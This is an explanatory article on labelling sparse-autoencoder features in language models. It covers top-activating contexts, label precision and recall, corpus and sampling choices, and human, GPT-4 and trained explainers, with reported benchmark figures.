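# Labelling the features of neural networks from the contexts that activate them

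## What a feature is and what a label claims about it

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In language models, much of this research deals with features, which are units of analysis that respond to some kinds of text and stay at zero on the rest. After training, features are numbered but have no names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it responds most strongly and write a short description, called a label, of what those texts share, such as "days of the week" or "errors in code". They rely on labels to find the features they want to monitor or adjust, but a label can sound plausible and still describe the feature incorrectly.

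### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each neuron in the network outputs a number called its activation. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero. We can learn what some neurons do by looking at the texts on which they fire.

Many neurons, however, are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network, Inception v1, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). No short label fits such a neuron. A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents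 more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of many neurons. This can work because only a few of the properties appear in any one piece of text. If the hypothesis is right, a label should describe the combination, which is a direction in the space of activations, rather than a single neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. Its input is x, the list of activations that the model holds at one token in one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f:

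f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. To compute it, the encoder multiplies x entry by entry with that feature's row of the matrix W_enc, adds up the products and adds the feature's bias, a fixed number from b_enc. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. The row works as a template, and a negative bias sets a bar that the match has to clear before the feature fires. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

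x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Every feature that fires adds its own column of W_dec to the result, in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make two things small at once, on average over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on most inputs, and λ sets its weight. In this penalty, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each f_i by the length of the feature's decoder column. Without that factor, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to match.

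Features greatly outnumber the neurons or dimensions they come from. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the SAE they studied most closely. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the typical size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which usually less than 1% are active on a given input. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, although about 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so the researchers got a feature numbered 31,164,353 and had to read texts to discover that it had something to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

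This kind of reading is older than SAEs. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues showed crowdworkers the images that most strongly activated a unit of a vision network and asked whether a proposed concept described them. Two years later Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, compared units with images that people had already annotated. In 2023 OpenAI applied the practice to language models on a large scale, using GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2. The great majority scored poorly, and OpenAI listed polysemantic neurons among the likely obstacles. Bricken and colleagues applied the same reading to SAE features later that year, and Templeton and colleagues did so for a production model in 2024. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers publish features and their labels, now lets users search more than 50 million features and similar vectors.

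### What a researcher sees

Each feature on Neuronpedia has its own page. A simple example is feature 5266 in an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on GPT-2 Small. Its page gives two labels: "specific days of the week", written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "occurrences of the day 'Monday'", written by GPT-4o mini.

The main evidence on a page of this kind is a list of top-activating contexts, the stretches of text in a corpus on which the feature fires most strongly. Shading shows how strongly the feature fires on each token. In the displays of Templeton and colleagues, it runs from white for zero to deep orange for the strongest activation, so a reader can see whether a feature responds to a single word, a phrase or a whole passage. One of the strongest contexts for their bridge feature is a fragment about hurrying to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset.

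A histogram next to the contexts usually shows how often the feature fires at each strength. The top contexts all come from its far right-hand end. The page also gives the feature's overall frequency. Feature 5266, for example, fires on 0.019% of tokens, which would be roughly 600 firings in the page's sample of about 3.1 million tokens. The top twenty contexts show only a small and unusual part of those firings.

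The page also lists output words that the feature promotes. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* explains that the list comes from multiplying the feature's decoder column by the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into scores for the next token. This doesn't require running any text through the model. For feature 5266, "Monday" scores highest at 3.29, followed by "Tuesday" at 2.82, with the other five days close behind. The list shows only the feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers.

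For this feature, the list is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors at the start and vectors into words at the end, and this SAE takes the vectors as input before the first layer changes them. A direction built from the vectors for day names will therefore score highly on day names, however the model later uses it.

The two labels also give opposite predictions about whether the feature fires on a sentence about Thursday. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, visitors can enter their own text and see the activations at once, which would show whether the feature fires on any sentence they try. How much testing a label needs depends on what its author means by it.

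### Three things "days of the week" can mean

On the most modest reading, a label about days of the week claims only that the texts where the feature fires most strongly contain a day of the week. To support this, somebody has to read those texts and check that the label fits them. The claim doesn't cover weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues found that the highest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones also included other monuments, similar bridges and related tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the paper, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be true, since weak activations can far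 outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that large activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, which is a reason to get those right first but doesn't make the label accurate for the weaker ones.

A stronger reading is that the feature fires on all text about days of the week and on no other text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a claim about "all and only" the inputs it describes. Testing this claim requires two samples. For "only", a researcher takes texts on which the feature fires, weakly as well as strongly, and checks whether they fit the label. For "all", the researcher takes texts that fit the label, found or written without regard to the feature, and checks whether the feature fires on them. A list of activating contexts cannot supply the second sample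 because it leaves out every text on which the feature did not fire.

Bricken and colleagues could run both checks for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because a program can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a handful of random examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places.

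Most concepts are harder to recognise by program, and Templeton and colleagues report that they had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) addresses this by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or better on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts. Nobody could have identified these 82 from their activating examples alone.

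The most ambitious reading is that the model uses the feature to represent days of the week. Even an exact correlation with the input is not enough to show this. An SAE learns from the model's activations, so a feature could in principle reflect a regularity in the text that the model encodes but never uses. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The top contexts would look the same in both cases.

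In GPT-2 Small, at least two features besides feature 5266 are labelled "days of the week". According to Neuronpedia, one promotes "afternoon", "evening" and "morning", which tend to follow the name of a day, and the other promotes plurals such as "Sundays" and "Mondays". Judging by the words they promote, the three features seem to do different jobs even though they share a label. Other features have a clear effect on the output, but the inputs that activate them are hard to characterize. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it.

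Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from intervention, which means changing the feature's activation while the model runs and observing the output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

### Label precision and label recall

The "all and only" reading can fail in two ways, each with its own measure. The table sorts texts by whether they fit the label and whether the feature fires. Its examples come from a GPT-2 neuron that Huang and colleagues examined, which GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The fourth cell, for texts that don't fit the label and don't make the feature fire, has no example because nearly all text belongs there.

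| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the label** | Hit: "Wednesday", in a sentence about a music class | Miss: "Thursday", in a sentence about groceries |
| **Text does not fit the label** | Stray firing: "Philadelphia", in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence | Correct silence: almost everything else |

Label precision is hits divided by hits plus misses, which is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires. Label recall is hits divided by hits plus stray firings, which is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. The "all and only" claim is true of a set of texts when both equal 1. Both formulas leave out the fourth cell, texts that neither fit the label nor activate the feature, because counting them would let a useless label score well on a rare feature. For example, a label saying that feature 5266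 never fires would be correct for 99.98% of tokens.

Making a label too broad lowers its precision, and making it too narrow lowers its recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "pet" has precision 1 and recall 1. "Animal" also has recall 1, but its precision is 0.5 because it covers the three pictures that don't activate the neuron. "Dog" has precision 1, but its recall is 0.67 because it misses the cat.

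Judging a label by reading top-activating contexts measures only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, and only among the strongest activations. A label that is too broad easily passes this check. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" still scores highly because it is true of each context in the list. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for labelling, describes the opposite mistake for a similar feature, where a label that covers "stop" only after "don't" has high precision but low recall.

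The word "sensitivity" can refer to either measure. Bricken, Templeton and their co-authors use it for how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present, which is label precision. Tian and colleagues mean nearly the same, but they compare new texts directly with the feature's activating examples instead of with a label. In statistics, though, sensitivity is another name for recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues give its textbook formula as their formula for recall. The meaning depends on whether the feature or the label is treated as the detector. If the feature detects day names, its sensitivity is the share of day names it fires on, but if the label predicts the feature, sensitivity is the share of firings that the label predicts. "Specificity" is also ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues use it for how often the concept is present when the feature fires, which is label recall, whereas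 in statistics it is the share of texts that don't fit the label on which the feature does not fire.

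## Choosing which contexts to read

A researcher first runs the model over a body of text, records where each feature fires and picks out a few dozen passages. The explainer, the person or language model that writes the label, sees only these passages, so the choice of text and passages limits what the label can get right.

### The corpus and its size

A feature can only get a label if it fires somewhere in the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, over 10 million tokens of web text in windows of 256 tokens. They used one SAE per layer, each with about 131,000 features. On average, about 30% of a layer's features fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Two hundred firings in 10 million tokens is a rate of 0.002%, about a tenth of the rate of the days-of-the-week feature in GPT-2 Small. If a feature fires only 15 times, its list of top contexts includes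 every context in which it fired.

Many of the silent features were silent only on this corpus. When the researchers switched to the Pile, a public text collection closer to the training data, the share of features firing fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. The share that never fired fell from 15% to 1%, or from nearly 20,000 features per layer to about 1,300. Longer windows also helped, and at 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the web text. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. The features that did fire were about equally easy to label on either corpus, so the main drawback of a poorly matched corpus was missing features.

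Public text can also lack a whole kind of input. Templeton and colleagues collected their contexts from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, instead of Anthropic's internal training data. They warn that neither contains the human-assistant conversations used to fine-tune Claude. A feature that responds to the format of those conversations might not activate on such a corpus, or might activate only on text that happens to resemble that format.

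Reading more text helps with rare features, up to a point. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens for their displays, ten from each of ten million contexts. Even so, 168 of their 4,096 features never fired, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of their analysis.

For common features, a larger corpus makes the top contexts less typical. The top twenty contexts of the days-of-the-week feature are about 3% of its firings in Neuronpedia's sample, but would be about 0.1% in a sample of 100 million tokens.

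### Windows, first tokens and duplicates

"Window length" can mean either the amount of text the model processes at a time, which limits what can influence an activation, or the length of the excerpt given to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues gave the model 256 tokens at a time but the explainer only 32. Bricken and colleagues displayed nine tokens, the one in question and four on either side.

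Short excerpts can leave out the text that explains an activation, because a language model's attention layers carry information forward from earlier tokens, sometimes from hundreds of tokens back. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the name of a function if the function adds numbers. It fires on "bar" when the code has defined "bar" to perform addition, but stays at zero when "bar" performs multiplication. If the definitions came 200 tokens before the names, forty 32-token excerpts would show function names without their definitions and with nothing else in common. An explainer could reasonably label the feature "function names in code". That label would fit every excerpt, so its recall would look perfect, but its precision would be poor because the feature does not fire on most function names.

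Paulo and colleagues expected their method to miss features of this kind and left them for later work. With longer excerpts, they would have had to show fewer examples or pay for a stronger explainer. They estimated that labelling a million features with short excerpts would cost $200. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, showed their explainer 40 sequences of 256 tokens each, eight times as much text per feature. When Paulo and colleagues varied the excerpt length, the labels' scores hardly changed. This suggests that short excerpts are adequate for the typical feature, but a median over several hundred features could stay the same even if the scores of a few long-range ones improved a great deal.

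The first token of a window is often a special marker for the beginning of the text and needs separate treatment. Paulo and colleagues discarded Gemma's activations at this position after learning that the SAEs were not trained on them. Quirke and colleagues also filtered out the marker.

Massive activations are another reason to be careful with the first position. Many language models produce these extremely large values at a few positions, and the values depend little on what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when they excluded the first position. Their SAEs for this model had 62 features that helped to reconstruct this direction and fired almost exclusively at the first position. With that position included, the top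 contexts of such a feature would be the openings of unrelated documents, and an explainer would find no common subject. Excluding the first position doesn't solve the problem for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance.

Web text is full of duplicated licence notices, menus and articles. Twenty copies of one notice provide only one piece of evidence, because a label based on any phrase in the notice would fit all twenty. Bricken and colleagues removed repeated examples before showing the rest to the explainer. This left only a few features short of examples, and they dropped any feature with fewer than 20 examples in total.

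### Sampling from the top, at random or by decile

The remaining choice is which part of the activation range to show. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in the contexts that activate them most strongly, and that their other meanings appear only at weaker activations. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of sampling the whole range, which can select very different contexts.

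In a hypothetical example, a feature fires 1,000 times, 900 of them at less than a tenth of its maximum, and an explainer reads 40 of the contexts. Sampling from the top gives the explainer the 40 strongest. Random sampling gives it about 36 from the weak group. Decile sampling sorts the firings by strength, divides them into ten groups of 100 and takes four from each, so exactly 36 come from the weak group.

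Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, divided the scale of activation strengths into equal intervals instead of dividing the list of firings into deciles. With ten intervals from zero to the maximum and four contexts from each, only four of the 40 contexts would come from the weak group. Both methods cover the whole range, but equal intervals give the reader mostly strong firings rather than the mostly weak ones that decile sampling gives.

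*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a middle course and samples 16 contexts with activations above the median. For the made-up feature, 400 of the 500 firings above the median would still be weaker than a tenth of the maximum.

Bricken and colleagues generated each automated label from 49 examples. Ten were from the top interval, two from each of twelve others and five from random text. The other ten showed the tokens that activated the feature most strongly, but in different contexts. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, these ten would contain "the" in other kinds of text, which could help the explainer infer that the word alone is not enough to activate the feature.

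Paulo and colleagues compared three of these methods on more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 activating contexts (ten from each decile) and 100 non-activating ones. For the fuzzing score, a language model used the label to judge whether the feature fires on the marked tokens in a context. For the detection score, it judged whether the feature fires anywhere in the context. The embedding score measured how well the similarity between label and context separated activating contexts from non-activating ones. Chance is 0.5 on all three scores, and the table gives medians.

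| Contexts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| By decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Random and decile sampling scored nearly the same, as expected, because a random sample contains on average about the same number of contexts from each decile. Both did better than sampling from the top on two scores and worse on the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. With decile sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.69 to 0.87. The number of contexts mattered about as much as where they were sampled from. Increasing the number from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and increasing it to 60 did not raise the score further.

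Labels written from the strongest contexts were better at rejecting text on which the feature does not fire but worse at recognising text that activates it, a trade-off that the medians do not show. Their accuracy fell quickly towards the lower deciles. Labels written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. The test somewhat favours these labels, because its activating contexts have the same mix of strengths as a decile sample. However, a test on the strongest contexts alone would not have revealed the weakness of the top-context labels, and Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying on a small part of the range.

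### Two labels that went wrong

Paulo and colleagues report one failure in each direction. The first involves a feature in layer 8 of Gemma. Given the feature's strongest contexts, the explainer produced a label for the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Given contexts from the whole range of activations, it produced a broader label that covered words for separation in space or time, such as "buffers", "zones" and "cushions", and also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broad label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

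Most of the words in the broad label begin with the same four letters, so the feature may respond largely to spelling. Its strongest activations are on chemical and digital buffers, which could make it look as if it responds to a concept. Neither label mentions spelling, though the broad one includes the words that suggest it.

In the second case, a feature in layer 32, the strongest contexts gave the better label. The explainer used them to write a description of food and events with food, often with leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given contexts from the whole range, it wrote a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than chance.

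The score of the good label suggests that the food feature's weak activations were meaningful, not noise that misled the explainer. On a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, a detection score of 0.89 means 22 mistakes. Even if all 22 were among the weaker half of the activating contexts, the food label would still be correct on 28 of those 50. Food was therefore present in much of the weak range, but the explainer failed to notice it among the other things in the excerpts.

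### Whether weak activations mean anything

How far down the activation range a label should reach depends on what causes the weak activations. One view is that they are mostly interference. An SAE has more features than the model has dimensions, so its feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and text that strongly activates one feature also matches others a little. Suppose two directions overlap by a tenth. An activation of 50 along one adds 5 to the other feature's match, and if that feature's bias is −3, it fires at 2 on unrelated text. Templeton and colleagues list interference as one possible reason their features become less specific at low strengths, and do not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. They also observed that zeroing activations below a threshold can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

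Quirke and colleagues describe a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top seven activation deciles, the feature seems to fire inside docstrings, the descriptive notes that programmers put in Python code. In the lower deciles it also fires on a variety of text outside code. The explainer saw contexts from all ten deciles and wrote a long label about special characters and symbols, with no mention of docstrings.

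They then tried to eliminate weak activations by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1, mainly in transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Features became easier to label on average, but some fired very often. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. These frequent features were hard to interpret, and when features were weighted by how often they fired, the binary version scored slightly worse than the ordinary one.

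Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into the frequent features. If so, weak activations contain information the network needs to make its predictions, even if nobody can label it. The evidence for this is mixed, however. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version still scored higher on fuzzing after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66.

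The opposite view is that weak activations have a meaning that the top contexts don't show. A feature's strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature might fire weakly on ideas related to its main subject. In an odd but recognisable example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for transit infrastructure fires strongly on trains, bridges and tunnels, and also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass a part through.

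The most direct measurements come from vision. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.522%. Even the top tenth accounted for only 31%.

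Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on the top 15 images would have left out the animals. Another neuron responded mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels.

These figures are consistent with the claim by Templeton and colleagues that the largest activations have the most impact. Fifteen images are 0.03% of the test set, so each had more than eight times the effect of an average image. The images with weaker activations had a larger combined effect because there were so many of them. SAE features, which are at zero on most inputs, may also behave differently from these neurons. Bricken and colleagues weighted the activations of their Arabic-script feature by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text, even though only a quarter of the weakest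 activations did. The weak activations of this feature therefore contributed little to the total. The same calculation for other features would show where the weak range deserves more attention.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a method that splits a vision neuron's activations into clusters by strength and labels each cluster separately. Masking one range of activations at a time showed that the networks used the whole range, which counts against treating weak activations as noise. But the labels for the lowest cluster had the least influence on the networks' decisions, and the paper calls these activations "unspecialized" because they could not be linked to any specific behaviour.

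### What speaks for each choice

Labels written from the strongest contexts tend to be short and specific, which makes these contexts a good choice for finding candidate features in a large collection. They also suit steering, which means amplifying a feature to influence the output. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get interesting results, so its behaviour at weak activations matters less for steering. Labels based only on the strongest contexts can miss a second meaning that appears at weaker activations, as with the snow-and-dogs neuron.

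Random sampling is better for monitoring, where the aim is to know what a feature's firing usually means. An alarm that goes off at any activation above zero will mostly go off at weak ones, and a random sample shows what those look like. But the sample may miss all the clearest examples. If a feature has fired 2,000 times, 40 random contexts will on average include less than one of its top twenty.

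Decile sampling has the same advantage and guarantees examples from every part of the list, which probably makes it the safer default. With either method, the explainer has the difficult task of finding a pattern in mostly weak examples.

Sampling contexts at equal intervals of activation strength gives the explainer more clear cases and shows where the pattern stops holding. A researcher can then add a threshold to the label. For the Arabic-script feature, "Arabic text, at activations above 5" is a much safer claim than "Arabic text". Sampling only above the median shows less about that boundary, but it leaves out the weakest half of the activations.

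If the budget allows, it may be best to write one label from the strongest contexts and another from the whole range, then test both on the same examples. This comparison would have selected the broad label for the buffer feature and the narrow one for the food feature.

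## Writing the label: people, language models and agents

The next step is to describe what the chosen contexts share. People wrote the first labels, but language models now write most of them because they are far cheaper. Some newer explainers also run experiments on the feature, and others label it from its direction without reading any text.

### Labelling by hand

A researcher who labels a feature on Neuronpedia usually reads the contexts that activate it most strongly and some that activate it less, then looks at the output words that the feature promotes and makes a first guess. The researcher tests this guess by typing in sentences that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't, and can also steer the model to see whether the feature affects the output as expected.

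In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts label 27 features of Gemma 2 2B in this way. They wanted labels of one or two short sentences that covered most of a feature's activations, had clear boundaries, stayed accurate in edge cases and mentioned any clear effect on the output. One of the labels covers "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and also "to" in "to date". An automated label for the same feature was "The phrase 'so far'".

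People can label only a small share of features this carefully. The GPT-2 Small SAE that contains the days-of-the-week feature has 24,576 features, and labelling them all at ten minutes each would take 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. When EleutherAI compared human and automated labels in 2024, one researcher labelled 35 features and language models labelled 350. The human and automated labels were similar.

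### GPT-4 as the explainer

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. It replied with a short description of what the tokens with high activations had in common. To score the description, GPT-4 used it to predict the activations, a procedure known as simulation scoring.

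Most of the labels scored poorly, and OpenAI found that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. The method also worked badly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

Labels were often too broad. Team member Leo Gao noticed this first. He also found a "don't stop" neuron, which, like the similar feature mentioned earlier, could easily be labelled "the word 'stop'".

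The team's remedy was to have GPT-4 revise its labels. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, the researchers ran them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 rewrote the label after seeing the activations. For the label "the word 'stop'", a useful counterexample would be "the bus stop was empty". It fits the label, so an activation of zero would show that the label is too broad.

Revision raised the scores, but it works only if GPT-4 writes sentences that can reveal the label's mistakes. If every sentence it wrote contained "don't stop", the neuron would fire each time and the label would be kept. EleutherAI describes a similar weakness in tests that use generated text, where a model might write many examples with "don't" and none with "won't".

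### What goes into an explainer prompt

Later prompts are easier to read. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use for SAE features shows each excerpt as ordinary text, with double angle brackets around the tokens that activated the feature. A list after the excerpt gives the activation strength of each marked token. In one sample, the marked phrase is "over the moon", and its three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. For features that fire on a large share of tokens, EleutherAI can mark only the tokens whose activation is above a chosen fraction of the excerpt's maximum.

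Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for a short description of what the excerpts share. The explainer may ignore uninformative excerpts, but it must not offer several labels or focus on listing the marked words. Their prompt leaves out the output words the feature promotes and includes no text on which the feature stays at zero.

The sample answer in the prompt shows why that second omission matters. The sample excerpts mark "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer reads "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". All three excerpts are cheerful, but a feature that fires on every idiom could have produced the same three. To tell whether sentiment matters, the explainer would need a gloomy idiom, such as "kicked the bucket", and its activation. An explainer that imitates the sample answer may add conditions that its evidence doesn't require,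 making the label too narrow and lowering its recall.

Paulo and colleagues tested some changes to the prompt, using the same three scores as in their comparison of sampling methods. The table gives median scores. A random label scores 0.51 on all three.

| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation strengths | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
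| With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Activation strengths helped very slightly. Chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, had the explainer list up to five marked words, note what the surrounding text had in common and then state a hypothesis. This took much longer and did not improve the labels. Members of the same team had seen this in earlier tests for EleutherAI, where models that reasoned first focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels. They suspected that the size of the models and their compression to save memory might be the cause. Both sets of tests used Llama models from 2024, so stronger explainers may benefit more from reasoning.

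Labels can fail for quite different reasons, which a median does not show. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand 50 labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written in a single step with EleutherAI's labelling software, and they rejected 19. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described a feature's input when its output explains the feature better, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong.

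They blame the errors of scope on prompts that rely on the most strongly activating contexts and leave out weaker activations and non-activating examples. Adding non-activating examples is the most direct remedy, and Bricken and colleagues had already included some in their prompt.

Promoted words can help to label features that are better explained by their output. When EleutherAI added reasoning, activation strengths and promoted words to its prompts, the scores did not improve significantly, but the promoted words did improve one label. A feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, fired on function words and punctuation, and the explainer could find no pattern in them. The list of promoted words began with "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer changed its label accordingly. Average scores are unlikely to reflect such an improvement because they measure how well a label predicts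 where a feature fires, while "promotes female pronouns" describes the feature's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example of a neuron that adds "John" to a model's output, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but whose automated label, written from activating contexts, doesn't include the name.

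Instructions to be brief mainly make labels easier to use. One rejected label used 89 words to list days of the week and expressions of time, while Parkhamchuk and Payne used 14 to describe temporal information in formal event announcements. Paulo and colleagues also believe that shorter labels are generally more useful, although they don't consider length when scoring labels.

The factual errors are harder to prevent by changing the prompt. One label described "short substrings", but the feature fired on tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this to current models' difficulty in spotting letter patterns from a handful of examples.

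### One feature from contexts to label

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their method with a feature whose activating excerpts include these five:

- "will contractively return"
- "will return to about its"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

They shortened the excerpts for the illustration, and the actual prompt contains many more.

A reader would probably say that all five are about going back to an earlier place or state. The explainer's label begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", which is much broader. It mentions "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context" only as something these words often indicate. The label is also too narrow grammatically, since "a return of responsibility" contains a noun.

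The scorer then uses this label on new excerpts. Some activate the feature, such as "We needed to go back-to" and a fragment about the term "regression", and others are unrelated, such as "baritone Christopher Dylan". Both the explainer's label and "going back to an earlier place or state" are good enough to sort these correctly. A sentence like "she walked into the room" would distinguish the two labels, because it describes directional movement but no return. Random text will contain some such sentences, but a prompt or a test could include them on purpose.

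### Explainers that read a direction

An explainer can also work without any contexts. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give a language model the feature's decoder column, which is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. As the explainer, they use the instruction-tuned version of the model that the feature comes from, so that the direction has the right number of dimensions. The prompt is the same for every feature and contains a placeholder. After the explainer's second layer, they add the direction v to the internal state h at the placeholder:

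h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The factor in brackets scales v to the length of h, so every feature arrives at a comparable strength.

The explainer first learns to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia, for between 10,000 and 40,000 features per layer. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features. A second language model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the original model. The candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation in any of the four texts. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label, and the best of those scoring at least 15% lower becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs shifts probability from the rejected labels to the preferred ones. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer.

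Feedback improved the explainer's label for the naval ships feature. After the first stage, the label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of ten sentences written from it strongly activated the feature. After one round of feedback, the label was about shipbuilding and naval history, and eight of ten sentences did. The final label was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all ten sentences strongly activated the feature.

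He and colleagues used the same test to compare explainers. A sentence counts as a success if it raises the feature's activation above half of the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. The table shows the average percentage of successful sentences for 300 features per layer, none of which SAEExplainer had seen in training.

| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 |
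|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Neuronpedia's default | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

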